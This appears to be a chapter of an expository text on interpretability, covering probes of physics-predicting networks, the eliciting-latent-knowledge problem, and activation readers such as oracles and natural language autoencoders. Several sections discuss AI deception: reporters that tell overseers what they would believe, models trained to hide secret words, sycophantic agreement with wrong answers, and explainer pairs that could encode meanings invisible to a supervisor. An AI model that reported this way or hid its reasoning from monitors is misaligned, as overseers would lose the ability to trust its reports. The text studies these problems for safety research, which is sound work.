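The Keplerian network creates a difficulty for anyone writing a specification, because it predicts correctly but in an ontology that a rule about force does not use. Suppose a spacecraft must never experience a gravitational pull above 2, in units where the pull at distance $r$ is $1/r^2$. If the controller's model describes orbits by their average radius $a$ and their eccentricity $e$ (how stretched they are), it may have no variable for pull. But the closest approach is $a(1-e)$, so the engineer can translate the rule into

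$$a(1-e) \ge \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.71$$

An orbit with $a = 1$ and $e = 0.5$ comes within 0.5 of the star, where the pull is 4, so it breaks the rule. An orbit with $a = 2$ and the same eccentricity satisfies it. This is a translation between ontologies of the kind de Blanc described, and it is exact for undisturbed orbits. If the spacecraft fires its engine or passes a second star, its path is no longer one ellipse, and the translated rule can give the wrong answer. Newton's version still works because the forces add up.

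Brodjian and colleagues found an even less convenient ontology in a network that predicts how two discs drift across a flat world. The network receives only a strip of pixels for each moment. Probes decoded the discs' positions well, but shifting the activations along the probes' directions did not move the discs in the network's next prediction. The network appears to shift its recent frames along and gradually refine a picture of the next one, without separately recording where the discs are. The researchers could still control it by training a second model to translate positions into activations. This method can set up a scene, but it provides no obvious variable that a rule about the distance between objects could refer to.

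### Fine-tuning as a measuring instrument

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that the inductive bias probe damages what it is meant to measure. Fine-tuning changes the network's weights, and because the new output layer starts with random weights, early updates can distort the layers beneath it. In a replication of the orbit experiment, they froze the network and fitted a linear probe instead. The probe recovered the inverse-square pattern in conditions outside the training range with a correlation above 0.90, compared with about 0.05 after fine-tuning.

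They also found that fine-tuning had discarded quantities that vary along an orbit, such as speed and distance, from the deeper layers and kept constant ones, such as mass. This fits the strange formulas in the original study, three of which contain a mass and no distance.

The results for fluids are less one-sided. In a simulation of turbulent gas, the frozen probe predicted the gas's internal energy with a correlation of 0.83, and full fine-tuning reached 0.81. Symbolic regression on the probe's predictions gave $E \approx 1.48P$, where $P$ is the pressure, while the true law for this gas is $E = 1.5P$. The match is good, but pressure was one of the network's inputs, so the probe mostly had to find a number that the network had received. A linear probe on the raw inputs did much worse (0.32), although multiplying the pressure by 1.5 and adding it up is a linear operation. That probe probably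 overfitted because there were so many raw inputs.

Which probe matters more in this dispute depends largely on what someone wants to do with the network. An engineer who plans to freeze a model and attach an alarm to its estimate of force should care about the frozen probe, because the alarm would read the same activations. A company that plans to fine-tune a general physics model for its own equipment should care more about the inductive bias probe. If fine-tuning on a few thousand examples destroys the representation of force, the company's own fine-tuning may do the same, so the company has little reason to dismiss the result as an artefact of the test. It should then run the frozen probe again on the fine-tuned model.

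### Recovering a formula from a neuron

A linear probe can also miss a quantity that a network stores on a distorted scale. Suppose a neuron computes the cube of the energy. The energy is all there, but a weighted sum will not recover it exactly. Patel and Wetzel (2025), in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Latent Spaces with Symbolic Gradients*, avoid the problem by comparing slopes. If a neuron $f$ computes some invertible function $\psi$ of a quantity $g$, the chain rule gives

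$$\nabla f(x) = \psi'(g(x))\, \nabla g(x)$$

The factor $\psi'$ is a single number at each point, so the gradients of $f$ and $g$ lie along the same line for any distortion. A program can therefore search for a short formula whose gradient points the same way as the neuron's at every test point. For example, a weight on a spring with position $x$ and velocity $v$ has energy $\frac12 v^2 + \frac12 x^2$, whose gradient is $(x, v)$. The cube of the energy has a gradient in the same direction.

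Patel and Wetzel trained small networks to judge whether two measurements came from the same trajectory. Energy helps with this because it stays constant along a trajectory and usually differs between trajectories. The search returned $v^2 + x^2$ for the spring, which is twice the energy. For a more complicated system with energy $\frac12 v^2 + \frac12 x^2 + e^{x+1}$, it returned $v^2 + x^2 + e^{x+1.684}$. This is nearly exact, since doubling the true energy gives an exponent of $x + 1.693$. The researchers did not have to tell the program which quantity to look for, as they would with a probe. But they had chosen a training task that rewards finding a conserved quantity, and each network stored that quantity in a single neuron, which large models seldom do.

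### Swirl in a fluid model

Walrus is a transformer with 1.3 billion weights that predicts fluids, plasmas and other continuous systems. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026), in *Sparse Probes and Murky Physics*, trained a sparse autoencoder on one of its middle layers and obtained 22,528 features. They tested these on shear flow, in which layers of fluid slide past each other and roll up into whirls. Their reference quantity was enstrophy, which measures the total amount of swirl:

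$$\mathcal{E} = \int |\omega|^2\, dx$$

Here $\omega$ is the vorticity, or how fast the fluid is spinning at each point.

In one simulation, the total activation of the best feature had a rank correlation of 0.85 with enstrophy. To see what chance would produce, Rosenfeld and Sonnewald shuffled the enstrophy values in time and recalculated the correlations, 99% of which were below 0.30. About 10% of all features, or over a thousand, passed that threshold (a figure caption gives 6%). They conclude that enstrophy does not identify the features that matter.

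The threshold is also too easy to pass. Enstrophy can only fall in a two-dimensional flow without stirring, so any feature that steadily fades during the simulation will have a high rank correlation with it, even if it has nothing to do with swirl. Shuffling destroys this trend, which makes an ordinary decline look significant. A fairer test would compare each feature with enstrophy at different places at the same moment, or across simulations at the same time step.

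The maps of where features were active gave mixed results. Early on, the same features were active in matching regions of two different simulations. One, for example, was active in alternate bands of fluid in both. By later time steps the match had mostly disappeared, and a feature's pattern could change completely from one step to the next.

Steering the same model gave more encouraging results. In *Physics Steering*, Fear, McCabe and colleagues (2025) subtracted the model's average activations on simulations with smooth flow from its average activations on simulations with whirls. Adding this difference to the activations for a smooth flow produced whirls, and subtracting it from those for a swirling flow removed them. Creating whirls is the more convincing result because Walrus predicts the change at each step, so an intervention that merely suppressed all change would also leave a smooth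 flow smooth.

The researchers made similar directions for diffusion and for the speed of the simulation. The direction for whirls, which they derived only from shear flow, also increased rotation in a simulation of colliding gases. In a model of two reacting chemicals, where nothing flows, it turned drifting spots into spirals. This suggests that the network represents rotation in general, or possibly just spiral-looking patterns.

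Fear and colleagues say they cannot yet tell whether the steered results are physically valid. Subtracting the full direction for whirls inverted the pressure pattern, whereas removing swirl should have flattened it. Using one averaged vector for all locations gave more sensible results but smaller whirls. In flows that were far from swirling naturally, the push needed to force a whirl distorted the pressure and velocity beyond recognition. Most of these judgements were made by eye, but some checks could be exact. For example, the fluid in the shear-flow simulations is incompressible, so its velocity must satisfy $\nabla \cdot u = 0$ everywhere, and one could measure whether a steered flow still does.

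The two studies don't contradict each other. They examined different layers, and only the steering study started from examples that people had sorted. For a specification that mentions swirl, the steering direction is currently the better candidate, but it needs a numerical comparison with the true vorticity.

### Speed and gravity in video generators

Video generators learn from footage without labels for physical quantities. In *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026) tested three open models that generate video by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. The researchers simulated balls rolling, colliding and flying through the air, with 200 videos of each. They added noise to the videos, ran them through the models and fitted linear probes to the activations around each ball. For comparison, they fitted the same kind of probe to the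 models' input. The table gives the $R^2$ for the activations, with the $R^2$ for the input in brackets.

| Quantity | Wan 2.1 | CogVideoX-1.5 | Open-Sora 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of a rolling ball | 0.98 (0.84) | 0.98 (0.85) | 0.91 (0.78) |
| Total momentum of two balls | 0.74 (0.50) | 0.76 (0.22) | 0.58 (0.59) |
| Strength of gravity | 0.92 (0.27) | 0.90 (0.21) | 0.61 (0.30) |

Gravity is the most interesting result because no single frame shows it. A model has to combine several frames to estimate it, and the probe could recover little about it from the input alone. The information was also concentrated around the ball, in 1% to 2% of the activations. When the researchers averaged over the whole picture, the $R^2$ for gravity fell below 0.25 in all three models.

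The probes kept their direction in new scenes but not their scale. In Wan 2.1, a speed probe fitted to a rolling ball had an $R^2$ of −2.27 on a rolling can, far worse than always guessing the average, but its predictions still rose and fell with the true speed (a correlation of 0.97). After the researchers adjusted the scale and zero point using ten videos of the can, the $R^2$ was 0.94. A speed limit written as a threshold on this probe would therefore need recalibrating for each new type of object or scene. Open-Sora's probes mostly failed to transfer even with the adjustment.

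Kneifl and colleagues could steer only whether a ball rolled left or right. They took 52 starting points from which each model made the ball roll left and pushed the activations towards "right". The ball changed direction in 45% of cases in Wan, 35% in CogVideoX and 31% in Open-Sora, while pushing towards "left" never made it roll right. But pushing towards "left" should have barely changed the videos, and in Open-Sora only 33% of them still clearly showed a ball rolling left, so the pushes were evidently strong enough to spoil many videos. The researchers had no working steering method for other quantities, such as speed and momentum, so it remains unknown whether the models use their representations of them.

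A probe for momentum also tests for a state rather than a law. Under the law, total momentum is the same before and after a collision, but a video generator can represent momentum accurately in real footage and still produce videos in which it changes. In *LAWFUL*, Chen, Parker and Arora (2026) say that a test of the law itself should intervene across the whole range of values, establish where the law stops holding inside the network, check that the network respects what the law forbids, and trace how a derived quantity moves through the computation. Their framework provides methods for the first two and only groundwork for the rest. They demonstrate it on a transformer that predicts radar signals from recordings of people moving, using the Doppler law $f = 2v/\lambda$, which relates the frequency shift $f$ to a body's speed $v$ and the radar's wavelength $\lambda$. Neither $f$ nor $v$ appears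 in the training data, so the network would have to construct both.

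## Training a model to report what it knows

Researchers can check a probe for force against Newton's law, but no law gives the correct values for "safe" or "hurt". Another approach is to train the model to answer questions about what it represents. People have to grade the answers during training, and they can only grade what they can judge themselves. Christiano and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center named this problem eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), and they explain it with an AI system that guards a diamond.

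### The guarded diamond

The diamond sits in a vault with so many sensors and moving parts that its owner can't operate them, so a system operates them with the help of a predictor. The predictor is a network that takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that would follow. The system tries many sequences in the predictor and carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to people.

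Some sequences look good only because the camera has been tampered with. For example, a thief might hang a picture of the diamond in front of the lens and leave with the real one. If the predictor correctly predicts that the camera will still show a diamond because of the picture, its internal state must reflect the tampering somehow. The developers therefore add a second component, the reporter, which reads that state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on cases where people can be sure of the answer, and hope that its answers will also be right when people would be fooled.

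Two very different reporters get every training answer right. Write $z$ for the predictor's internal state, $v(z)$ for everything a person could observe (the actions and the footage), and $\mathrm{Answer}(q, w)$ for the answer to question $q$ in a situation $w$ described in human terms. The direct translator converts the predictor's state into human terms with a translation $\phi$, as de Blanc's agent had to:

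$$R_{\text{translator}}(q, z) = \mathrm{Answer}\big(q,\ \phi(z)\big)$$

The human simulator works out what a person would believe, $B$, after seeing the actions and the footage:

$$R_{\text{simulator}}(q, z) = \mathrm{Answer}\big(q,\ B(v(z))\big)$$

| Case | What the camera shows | Translator: is the diamond there? | Simulator: is the diamond there? | Can people label it correctly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
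| Nobody comes | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief carries the diamond out in full view | An empty pedestal | No | No | Yes |
| A thief hangs a picture, but it slips | The theft behind the picture | No | No | Yes |
| A thief hangs a picture between two frames and takes the diamond | The diamond | No | **Yes** | No |
| A fault blanks out the diamond, which is safe | An empty pedestal | Yes | **No** | No |

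The first three rows can go into the training data, and both reporters have the same error on them. If the people labelling the data make even one mistake, the simulator does better, because it copies the mistake. The photographs of tanks and clouds also failed to separate two possible rules, but somebody could have fixed that by photographing a tank on a sunny day. Here, the cases that would separate the two reporters are the ones people get wrong. If the system then searches for actions that make a simulator answer "yes", it will favour actions that fool the camera.

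### Better labels

Christiano and colleagues test training methods with thought experiments. One person proposes a method, and another looks for any conceivable predictor for which it would produce a dishonest reporter. A single counterexample is enough to reject the method, however unlikely that predictor is. The counterexamples below therefore show that a method isn't guaranteed to produce an honest reporter, though it might still do so on a real network.

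The most obvious improvement is to get labels from somebody who knows more than the camera shows. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then record what really happened. A reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer would get these cases wrong, but one that imitates an extremely thorough viewer could get them right. If people could think of a hundred ways to hack the camera, this reporter would check for all hundred and catch the operator every time. It would still miss an attack that relies on some fact about transistors that no human knows.

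People could learn such facts from AI assistants before labeling anything. The counterexample is that training a network to predict something may take much less effort than finding an explanation that people can follow. Christiano and colleagues compare a network that predicts how proteins fold with one that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. If explanations take far more effort, the vault's predictor will always represent facts that its human judges have not yet learned.

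People could also skip the explanations and adopt whatever model of the world predicts best, searching for it with the same computing power that would have trained the predictor. They would then know as much as the predictor. But the best model might have no variable for "diamond" or "thief", so people using it couldn't tell whether the diamond was there. They would have to find the diamond in an unfamiliar ontology, which is the problem they started with.

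### Why honest translation can cost more

If better labels can't separate the two reporters, a penalty during training might. A penalty on complexity would favor the translator only if the translator is simpler than the simulator. It may be, because it needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms, whereas the simulator needs a whole model of how people reason. But the translator can grow without any obvious limit as the predictor becomes more detailed or its concepts less like ours, while the simulator's size depends on how complicated people's model of the world is.

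Christiano and colleagues make this precise with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are alive or dead and change according to three simple rules. Their predictor uses the rules to track every cell. The people in this world see only how many cells are alive in each 1,000-by-1,000 block. They explain what they see with a few kinds of object, such as one that moves diagonally. The predictor has no variable for these objects, so the translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each one, while the simulator only has to store how the objects behave.

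Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are five kinds of object and that people's model of their behaviour takes 10,000 bits to write down. If each object fits into a square of 3 by 3 cells, its pattern takes at most nine bits, so the translator needs at most 45 bits for all five. A penalty on complexity then strongly favours the translator. If each object fills a square of 1,000 by 1,000 cells, the five patterns can take up to five million bits, unless they happen to have a shorter description. People's model still takes 10,000 bits, because a rule such as "moves diagonally" doesn't get longer when the objects get bigger, so the same penalty now favours the simulator.

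The example shows that a good predictor and a clear human concept do not guarantee a translation between them that takes little compute, though real predictors may be nothing like the one in the example. The theorem about natural latents does not guarantee such a translation either.

A penalty on computing time has a similar weakness, because matching a pattern of a million cells takes longer than matching nine. But it does favour the translator in one way, because the translator can reuse conclusions the predictor has already reached, whereas the simulator has to work out from the footage what a person would believe every time. Exploiting this advantage requires training cases that are hard for the simulator but not for the translator. An encrypted message wouldn't work, for example, because the predictor may not be able to decipher it either. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out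 that a clever dataset would give the translator a lasting advantage, and they were more hopeful about this approach than about penalising complexity.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers rewarding reporters that read only the early stages of the predictor's computation. The translator can answer once the predictor has worked out that the thief takes the diamond, while the simulator needs the finished footage. But a careful thief might tamper with the camera first and decide later whether to steal anything. The predictor could then establish that people will believe the diamond is safe before it establishes whether it is. A reporter rewarded for using only early stages could learn to answer "yes" as soon as the predictor has established either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so.

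### Checking answers against each other

A simulator's answers can each look reasonable but together form a strange pattern. Suppose that certain actions repeatedly read one address in the computer's memory, which can corrupt the camera's data. The predictor correctly assigns a 49% chance that these actions lead to tampering, but people think the chance is 1%. Both the predictor and people give the vault a 1% chance of stopping the thief. The diamond looks safe if the camera is tampered with or the thief is stopped, so the predictor assigns about a 50% chance that it will look safe.

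The simulator has to explain that half with human beliefs. A person would consider tampering and a successful defence equally likely explanations, and would think it a remarkable coincidence if both had happened.

| Reporter | Tampering | Successful defence | Both | Both, if the two were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | 0.49% | 0.49% |
| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | 0.25% | 6.2% |

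Christiano and colleagues give 0.5% for both in the simulator's case, as a share of the cases where the diamond looks safe. In the simulator's answers, two unrelated events almost never happen together. Developers could penalise reporters for such patterns without knowing what happened in any single case.

The counterexample is a reporter that learns to hide the pattern by adjusting its answers. To do this, it needs information about where people's expectations are wrong, but it may not need the whole predictor to get it. A model only twice as detailed as the human one might reveal most of the errors, with a tiny fraction of the work needed to translate from a predictor a trillion times as large. Christiano and colleagues call their argument "very far from watertight", and consistency checks remain part of several of the approaches they find most promising.

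In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center held a contest for new ideas. According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, although most submissions explored approaches it had already considered. One proposal required the reporter to be continuous, so that small changes in the world lead to small changes in its answers. For example, a thief might raise a screen in front of the camera in one second, then in half a second, and so on, until the tenth attempt is too fast for the camera to catch. The translator gives nearly the same answers about attempts nine and ten, but the simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe". A small change is hard to define, because if the predictor stores its beliefs as sentences, inserting the word "not" barely changes its internal state but can greatly change the world it describes.

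Other entrants suggested starting with a predictor so simple that honest translation is the easiest solution, then updating the reporter a little each time the predictor improves. Many machine-learning researchers similarly hope that a model which becomes honest early in training will stay honest. The Alignment Research Center replied that a predictor might add a new way of modelling the world, as if it switched from tracking objects to tracking cells. The reporter would then have to learn a second translation from scratch, and simulating people for the new part might be easier.

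### Can any automatic method work?

These counterexamples leave open whether somebody will find a better penalty. A more general argument concerns automated ontology identification, meaning any automatic method that finds a human concept in a predictor from a limited set of labelled cases. Let $E_0$ be a set of cases that people can label with certainty, and suppose a method has two guarantees. It never answers "yes" when the truth is "no", and it answers "yes" for at least one case outside $E_0$. That answer must be right, so the developers can add the case to the training data, train a new predictor and run the method again:

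$$E_0 \subset E_1 \subset E_2 \subset \dots$$

As long as new predictors that contain the necessary information can be found, there is no reason for the process to stop before it covers every case. A method that generalises a little would then generalise completely, even to cases so strange that people would have to decide what the word should mean.

Suppose a surgical robot turns a pet dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ works, but the dog starves because its body can't use ordinary food. We wouldn't want to call this dog healthy, but we would call a mirror-image diamond a diamond. The difference comes from what we want from dogs and diamonds, and labels for ordinary cases don't seem to contain that information. Extending the word to such cases requires knowing our values, and stopping at the right point seems to require the same knowledge. On this view, no method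 that learns only from a narrow set of factual questions can have both guarantees.

The argument is not a proof, partly because the process could run forever without reaching the strange cases. For example, if each round extends the range of cases half as far as the previous round did, the total extension never exceeds twice the first one.

Critics also object that the argument begins with questions that have objective answers and ends with questions whose meaning is in doubt. If its set of cases contains only clear ones, a method can eventually answer them all without any information about our values. There was little reason to believe that a method with these guarantees existed if the set also includes unclear cases. Christiano and colleagues ask only for answers to clear questions. They count a thief who swaps the diamond for a fake as a clear case, but not one who replaces its atoms one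 by one over many years.

Another reply is that a reporter can answer "ambiguous". A system that carries out only plans that get a definite "yes" could keep the diamond safe without settling every odd case. But somebody has to recognise which cases are odd, and people who had never heard of mirror-image molecules would think the dog was clearly healthy. Still, some extensions are surely harmless, such as anything that follows logically from the labelled cases. The argument therefore gives good reason to doubt that a narrow set of labels can extend a word to everything, but much less reason to doubt that it can extend the word far enough to be useful. That may be enough for "diamond", but someone writing a rule about health would need to think harder about what to ask.

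*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) takes a more formal approach. It defines the problem as designing a training strategy that produces a capable system that honestly reports its beliefs. It models the agent and its environment with causal diagrams that separate what is observable from what is latent, and derives impossibility results from this framework. The paper still expresses hope that experimental researchers will follow up with proposals for frontier systems.

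### Experiments with trained models

Experiments have so far tested easier versions of the problem. In December 2023, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* introduced 12 datasets and a set of language models fine-tuned to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes, especially on the middle layers, usually recovered the correct answer even when the model's output was wrong. The best method was logistic regression on contrast pairs (prompts that give opposite answers to the same question).

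This result is encouraging for penalties on complexity, because a linear probe is about the simplest reporter possible. In these models, an honest answer often takes no more than a weighted sum of activations. But the researchers chose questions they knew the answers to, and trained the models to get them wrong in a known way. The models had also learned the relevant concepts from human text, so there was little to translate. This resembles the Game of Life with small objects, where even the theory predicts that honest translation is simple.

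In a related 2025 experiment, described in *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026), Cywiński and colleagues trained "secret-keeper" models to use a piece of information, such as a secret word or the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. Like a dishonest reporter, these models withhold what they know, but the secrets are again things people have ordinary words for.

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) trained the model's answers directly instead of probing its activations. Their idea is to tell the model during training how reliable its judge is, then tell it when it is in use that the judge is excellent. Several contest entrants had proposed something similar. The center objected that a perfect judge never appears in the training data, so nothing in training determines how the model will respond to one.

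In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, saw a one-digit addition problem with a user's answer and had to say whether the answer was correct. To reward flattery, the researchers gave the model $s$ points for agreeing with a wrong answer and 1 point for saying it was wrong, where $s$ varied between 0.5 and 1.5. They trained nine models in each of three groups. The first group saw a label with the value of $s$, the second saw no label, and the third saw shuffled labels. The researchers then tested the models with a label of 0%, which means the judge gives no credit for false agreement.

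| Training | Wrongly agreed with the user | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| No label | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Shuffled labels | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct labels | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The two figures for the untrained model add up to 100%, which suggests that it agreed with almost everything and that about half of the users' answers were wrong. With correct labels, six of the nine models learned to follow the label and three remained sycophantic. If those three still wrongly agreed about 47% of the time, the other six did so about 9% of the time.

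This is a real improvement, but the reward made it fairly easy. Whenever $s$ was below 1, contradicting a wrong user earned more than agreeing. If the values of $s$ were evenly spread, half of the training labels rewarded honesty, and the 0% label only continued in the same direction. Without labels, agreeing and contradicting earned the same on average, so it isn't surprising that the models trained without them hardly changed. In the vault, by contrast, if no judge can detect a theft, no judge in the training data can reward the reporter for revealing it.

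A second experiment by Harris and colleagues comes closer to this, because none of its training data showed the desired behaviour. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on political articles labelled with four slants, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, and then asked it for "unbiased" ones. Its responses were even-handed 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% for a model trained on the same articles without labels. The original model had scored 82.0%, so the labels recovered less than half of the loss caused by training on biased articles. The model had also learned the word "unbiased" in its earlier training. A language model from the same family as the one that wrote the articles graded the responses, and Harris and colleagues treat the result as only a rough indication.

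None of these experiments combines a judge whom the model can fool with a concept that takes a lot of computation to translate. Researchers could test the first condition by showing labellers the footage from one camera and withholding the footage from a second. If somebody tampered with the visible camera, a translator's answers would still match the hidden footage, unlike a simulator's. To test the second condition, researchers could train a predictor on the Game of Life and enlarge the objects until the reporter switches from translating to simulating people. An engineer with a robot arm can already run a version of the first test. Supervisors would label "Was anyone hurt?" from video, and the engineer would compare the reporter's answers with medical examinations withheld from both the supervisors and the training data.

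## Translating activations into plain language

A probe for "hurt" returns a number, and someone has to choose that concept before fitting the probe. An activation reader takes an activation and returns words, so its output can include concepts nobody thought to look for. The two leading kinds are language models. Activation oracles answer questions about an activation, while natural language autoencoders describe one without needing a question. Both write fluent English even when the content is wrong.

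### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned a copy of a language model to accept the original model's activations as part of its prompt. A prompt might consist of "Layer 18", three placeholder tokens and the question "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the copy's second layer, a program adds one of the original model's activations, $v$, to the copy's own activation $h$ at each placeholder:

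$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The scaling gives the added vector the same length as $h$, so only the direction of $v$ matters.

This training needs questions with known answers, and Karvonen and colleagues assembled about a million examples from three sources. Some questions were about an instruction that had told the assistant how to behave in a conversation, such as to talk like a pirate. Others were yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review is positive, adapted from seven existing datasets. For the rest, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the activations. These last examples need no labelling, because the answer is already in the text.

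One test used Cywiński and colleagues' secret-keeper models, 20 of which hint at a word but never write it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations. The word appeared nowhere in the text, so the oracle must have found information that fine-tuning had put into the model.

On ordinary text, an oracle can often answer by roughly reconstructing the text and answering from that, as any reader could. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists this among the main problems with current oracles, along with false answers and answers too vague to check. It suggests that the training questions may encourage these problems. If the activation often doesn't contain the answer to a training question, the oracle can do no better than guess or stay vague.

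### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the need for known answers. They train two copies of the model at Anthropic. The verbaliser $V$ turns an activation $h$ into a text $z$ of up to about 500 tokens, called an explanation. The reconstructor $R$ receives only the text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises the average squared error of the round trip:

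$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim V(\cdot \mid h)}\big[\lVert h - R(z) \rVert_2^2\big]$$

The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h \lVert h - \bar h \rVert_2^2}$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. This is the $R^2$ used for probes, applied to a whole activation.

This loss does not require $z$ to be readable. In early experiments, some runs ended in garbled text even as the score rose, so the researchers begin with a warm start. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, reads text snippets cut off at random points and summarises what a language model would be "thinking about" at each cutoff. The verbaliser learns to write the summary from the activation at that point, and the reconstructor learns to predict the activation from the summary. This usually gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

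Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbaliser for texts that lead to good reconstructions and penalises it for drifting too far from its starting point. The reconstructor keeps learning from the new texts. The trained pairs explain a fraction of 0.6 to 0.8 of the variance in the activations. At 0.7, the squared error is 30% of the error from always predicting the average activation.

### Rabbits and Russian replies

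Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". The explanation of its activation at the end of the first line already contained "rabbit", which suggests that the model had planned the rhyme. To test this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the explanation. They ran the original and edited explanations through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation at the same point. When they added the difference at sufficient strength, "rabbit" disappeared from the endings, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common. The edit succeeded only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd.

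The edit shows that the reconstructor can turn "mouse" into a direction that affects the poem. It is weaker evidence that the model had planned "rabbit", since a push towards mice might work without such a plan. The push could also just make the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment addressed this last objection. The instructions rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 usually gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and steered the model with the difference. It then gave odd numbers more often, although the edit did not name a number to output.

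Early versions of Opus 4.6 also sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case, the explanations mentioned Russian well before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". In five such transcripts, each with a different language, the explanations repeatedly mentioned the language the model was about to use, so the researchers suspected that somebody had translated the prompts in some training data into English but left the replies in the original language. They searched for such data and found it. The discovery is convincing because it doesn't depend on trusting the explanations, which the researchers used only to decide where to look.

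### False details

The explanation of the couplet also quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such inventions are common but usually related to the text. For a passage about Korean history, an explanation might name a historical source that the passage doesn't mention. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about specific details. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were also more reliable than those that appeared once.

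Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, checked the four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in the autoencoders' explanations were unsupported or contradicted by the source text. However, a model that read only the explanations could still pick the true continuation of the text from ten options at least 96% of the time. The 76% to 93% range may be somewhat too high, because a correct claim about what the open model was going to write next could count as unsupported.

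One of their examples suggests how false text can be useful. The source gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation offered three wrong names, "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell", but their surnames share the letters "ell" with the real one, which may have helped the reconstructor. More generally, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation while describing it wrongly. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore judges each claim separately, and counts it as faithful only if it is true of the activation and grounded in it.

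Better reconstruction doesn't seem to reduce false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, and Lek and colleagues found that it rose when they repeated the training on three open models. Directly rewarding true claims helps more. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added a judge that rewarded true claims for the last 50 training steps, and the explanations became substantially more accurate. When the judge was present throughout training, the explanations became vague. The judge can also check only claims about the text, so the training doesn't directly reward being right about things the judge can't check, as with reporters that learn to imitate human judgement.

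### Swapping two words

Even a perfect reconstruction would not show that the words in an explanation have their ordinary meanings. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves this with an argument that needs only two words. Suppose a model has two possible activations, one when a worker is hurt and one when the worker is safe. One verbaliser and reconstructor use "hurt" and "safe" as people do. A second pair swaps the two words when writing and swaps them back when reading, so it reconstructs the activations equally well.

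| Worker | Activation | Ordinary pair writes | Swapped pair writes | Activation that both pairs rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurt | (1, 0) | "hurt" | "safe" | (1, 0) |
| Safe | (0, 1) | "safe" | "hurt" | (0, 1) |

Both pairs have an FVE of 1, but a supervisor who reads the second pair's explanations is wrong every time. In general, let $\sigma$ be any relabelling that gives each text a different replacement, so that $\sigma^{-1}$ can undo it. The relabelled verbaliser is $\sigma \circ V$ and the relabelled reconstructor is $R \circ \sigma^{-1}$. Together they give

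$$(R \circ \sigma^{-1}) \circ (\sigma \circ V) = R \circ V$$

The relabelling cancels out, so it doesn't change any score that depends only on the rebuilt activation. Even a high score of this kind therefore can't guarantee that the words mean what a person would take them to mean.

The proof shows only that a swap is possible. The warm start teaches both models ordinary English, and the penalty for drifting discourages them from leaving it. The rabbit experiment also counts against a swap, at least for the words in that edit, because the edit could have worked only if the reconstructor connected "mouse" with mice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing explanations or translating them into French barely lowered the FVE, which would be surprising if the two models relied on a code that depended on exact wording.

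Denamganaï looked for private codes by giving one autoencoder's explanations to another's reconstructor. For Qwen2.5-7B, the outside reconstructor distinguished true descriptions from false ones just as well as the original. For Gemma-3-12B, the original reconstructor had an advantage of 12 percentage points, but this disappeared when the true descriptions were reworded. So an explainer and its reconstructor can develop some conventions that don't carry over to other reconstructors, though nothing as drastic as the swap in the table.

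The warm start can also go wrong without any code. Denamganaï cites an experiment by Zhang and Turner, who deliberately started an autoencoder on implausible explanations. Its FVE was 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a normal autoencoder, but a judge found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% of the normal one's.

### True accounts and close rivals

A supervisor needs to distinguish a true account of what the model is processing from a similar false one. Denamganaï tested this on about 95 conversations for each of the same two models. A language model wrote short true accounts of each conversation, then made up to eight altered versions of each account by changing one or two claims, for instance from "trademark" to "copyright". A separate judge model read the autoencoder's explanation of one activation near the end of the conversation and chose the account that best fitted the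 explanation.

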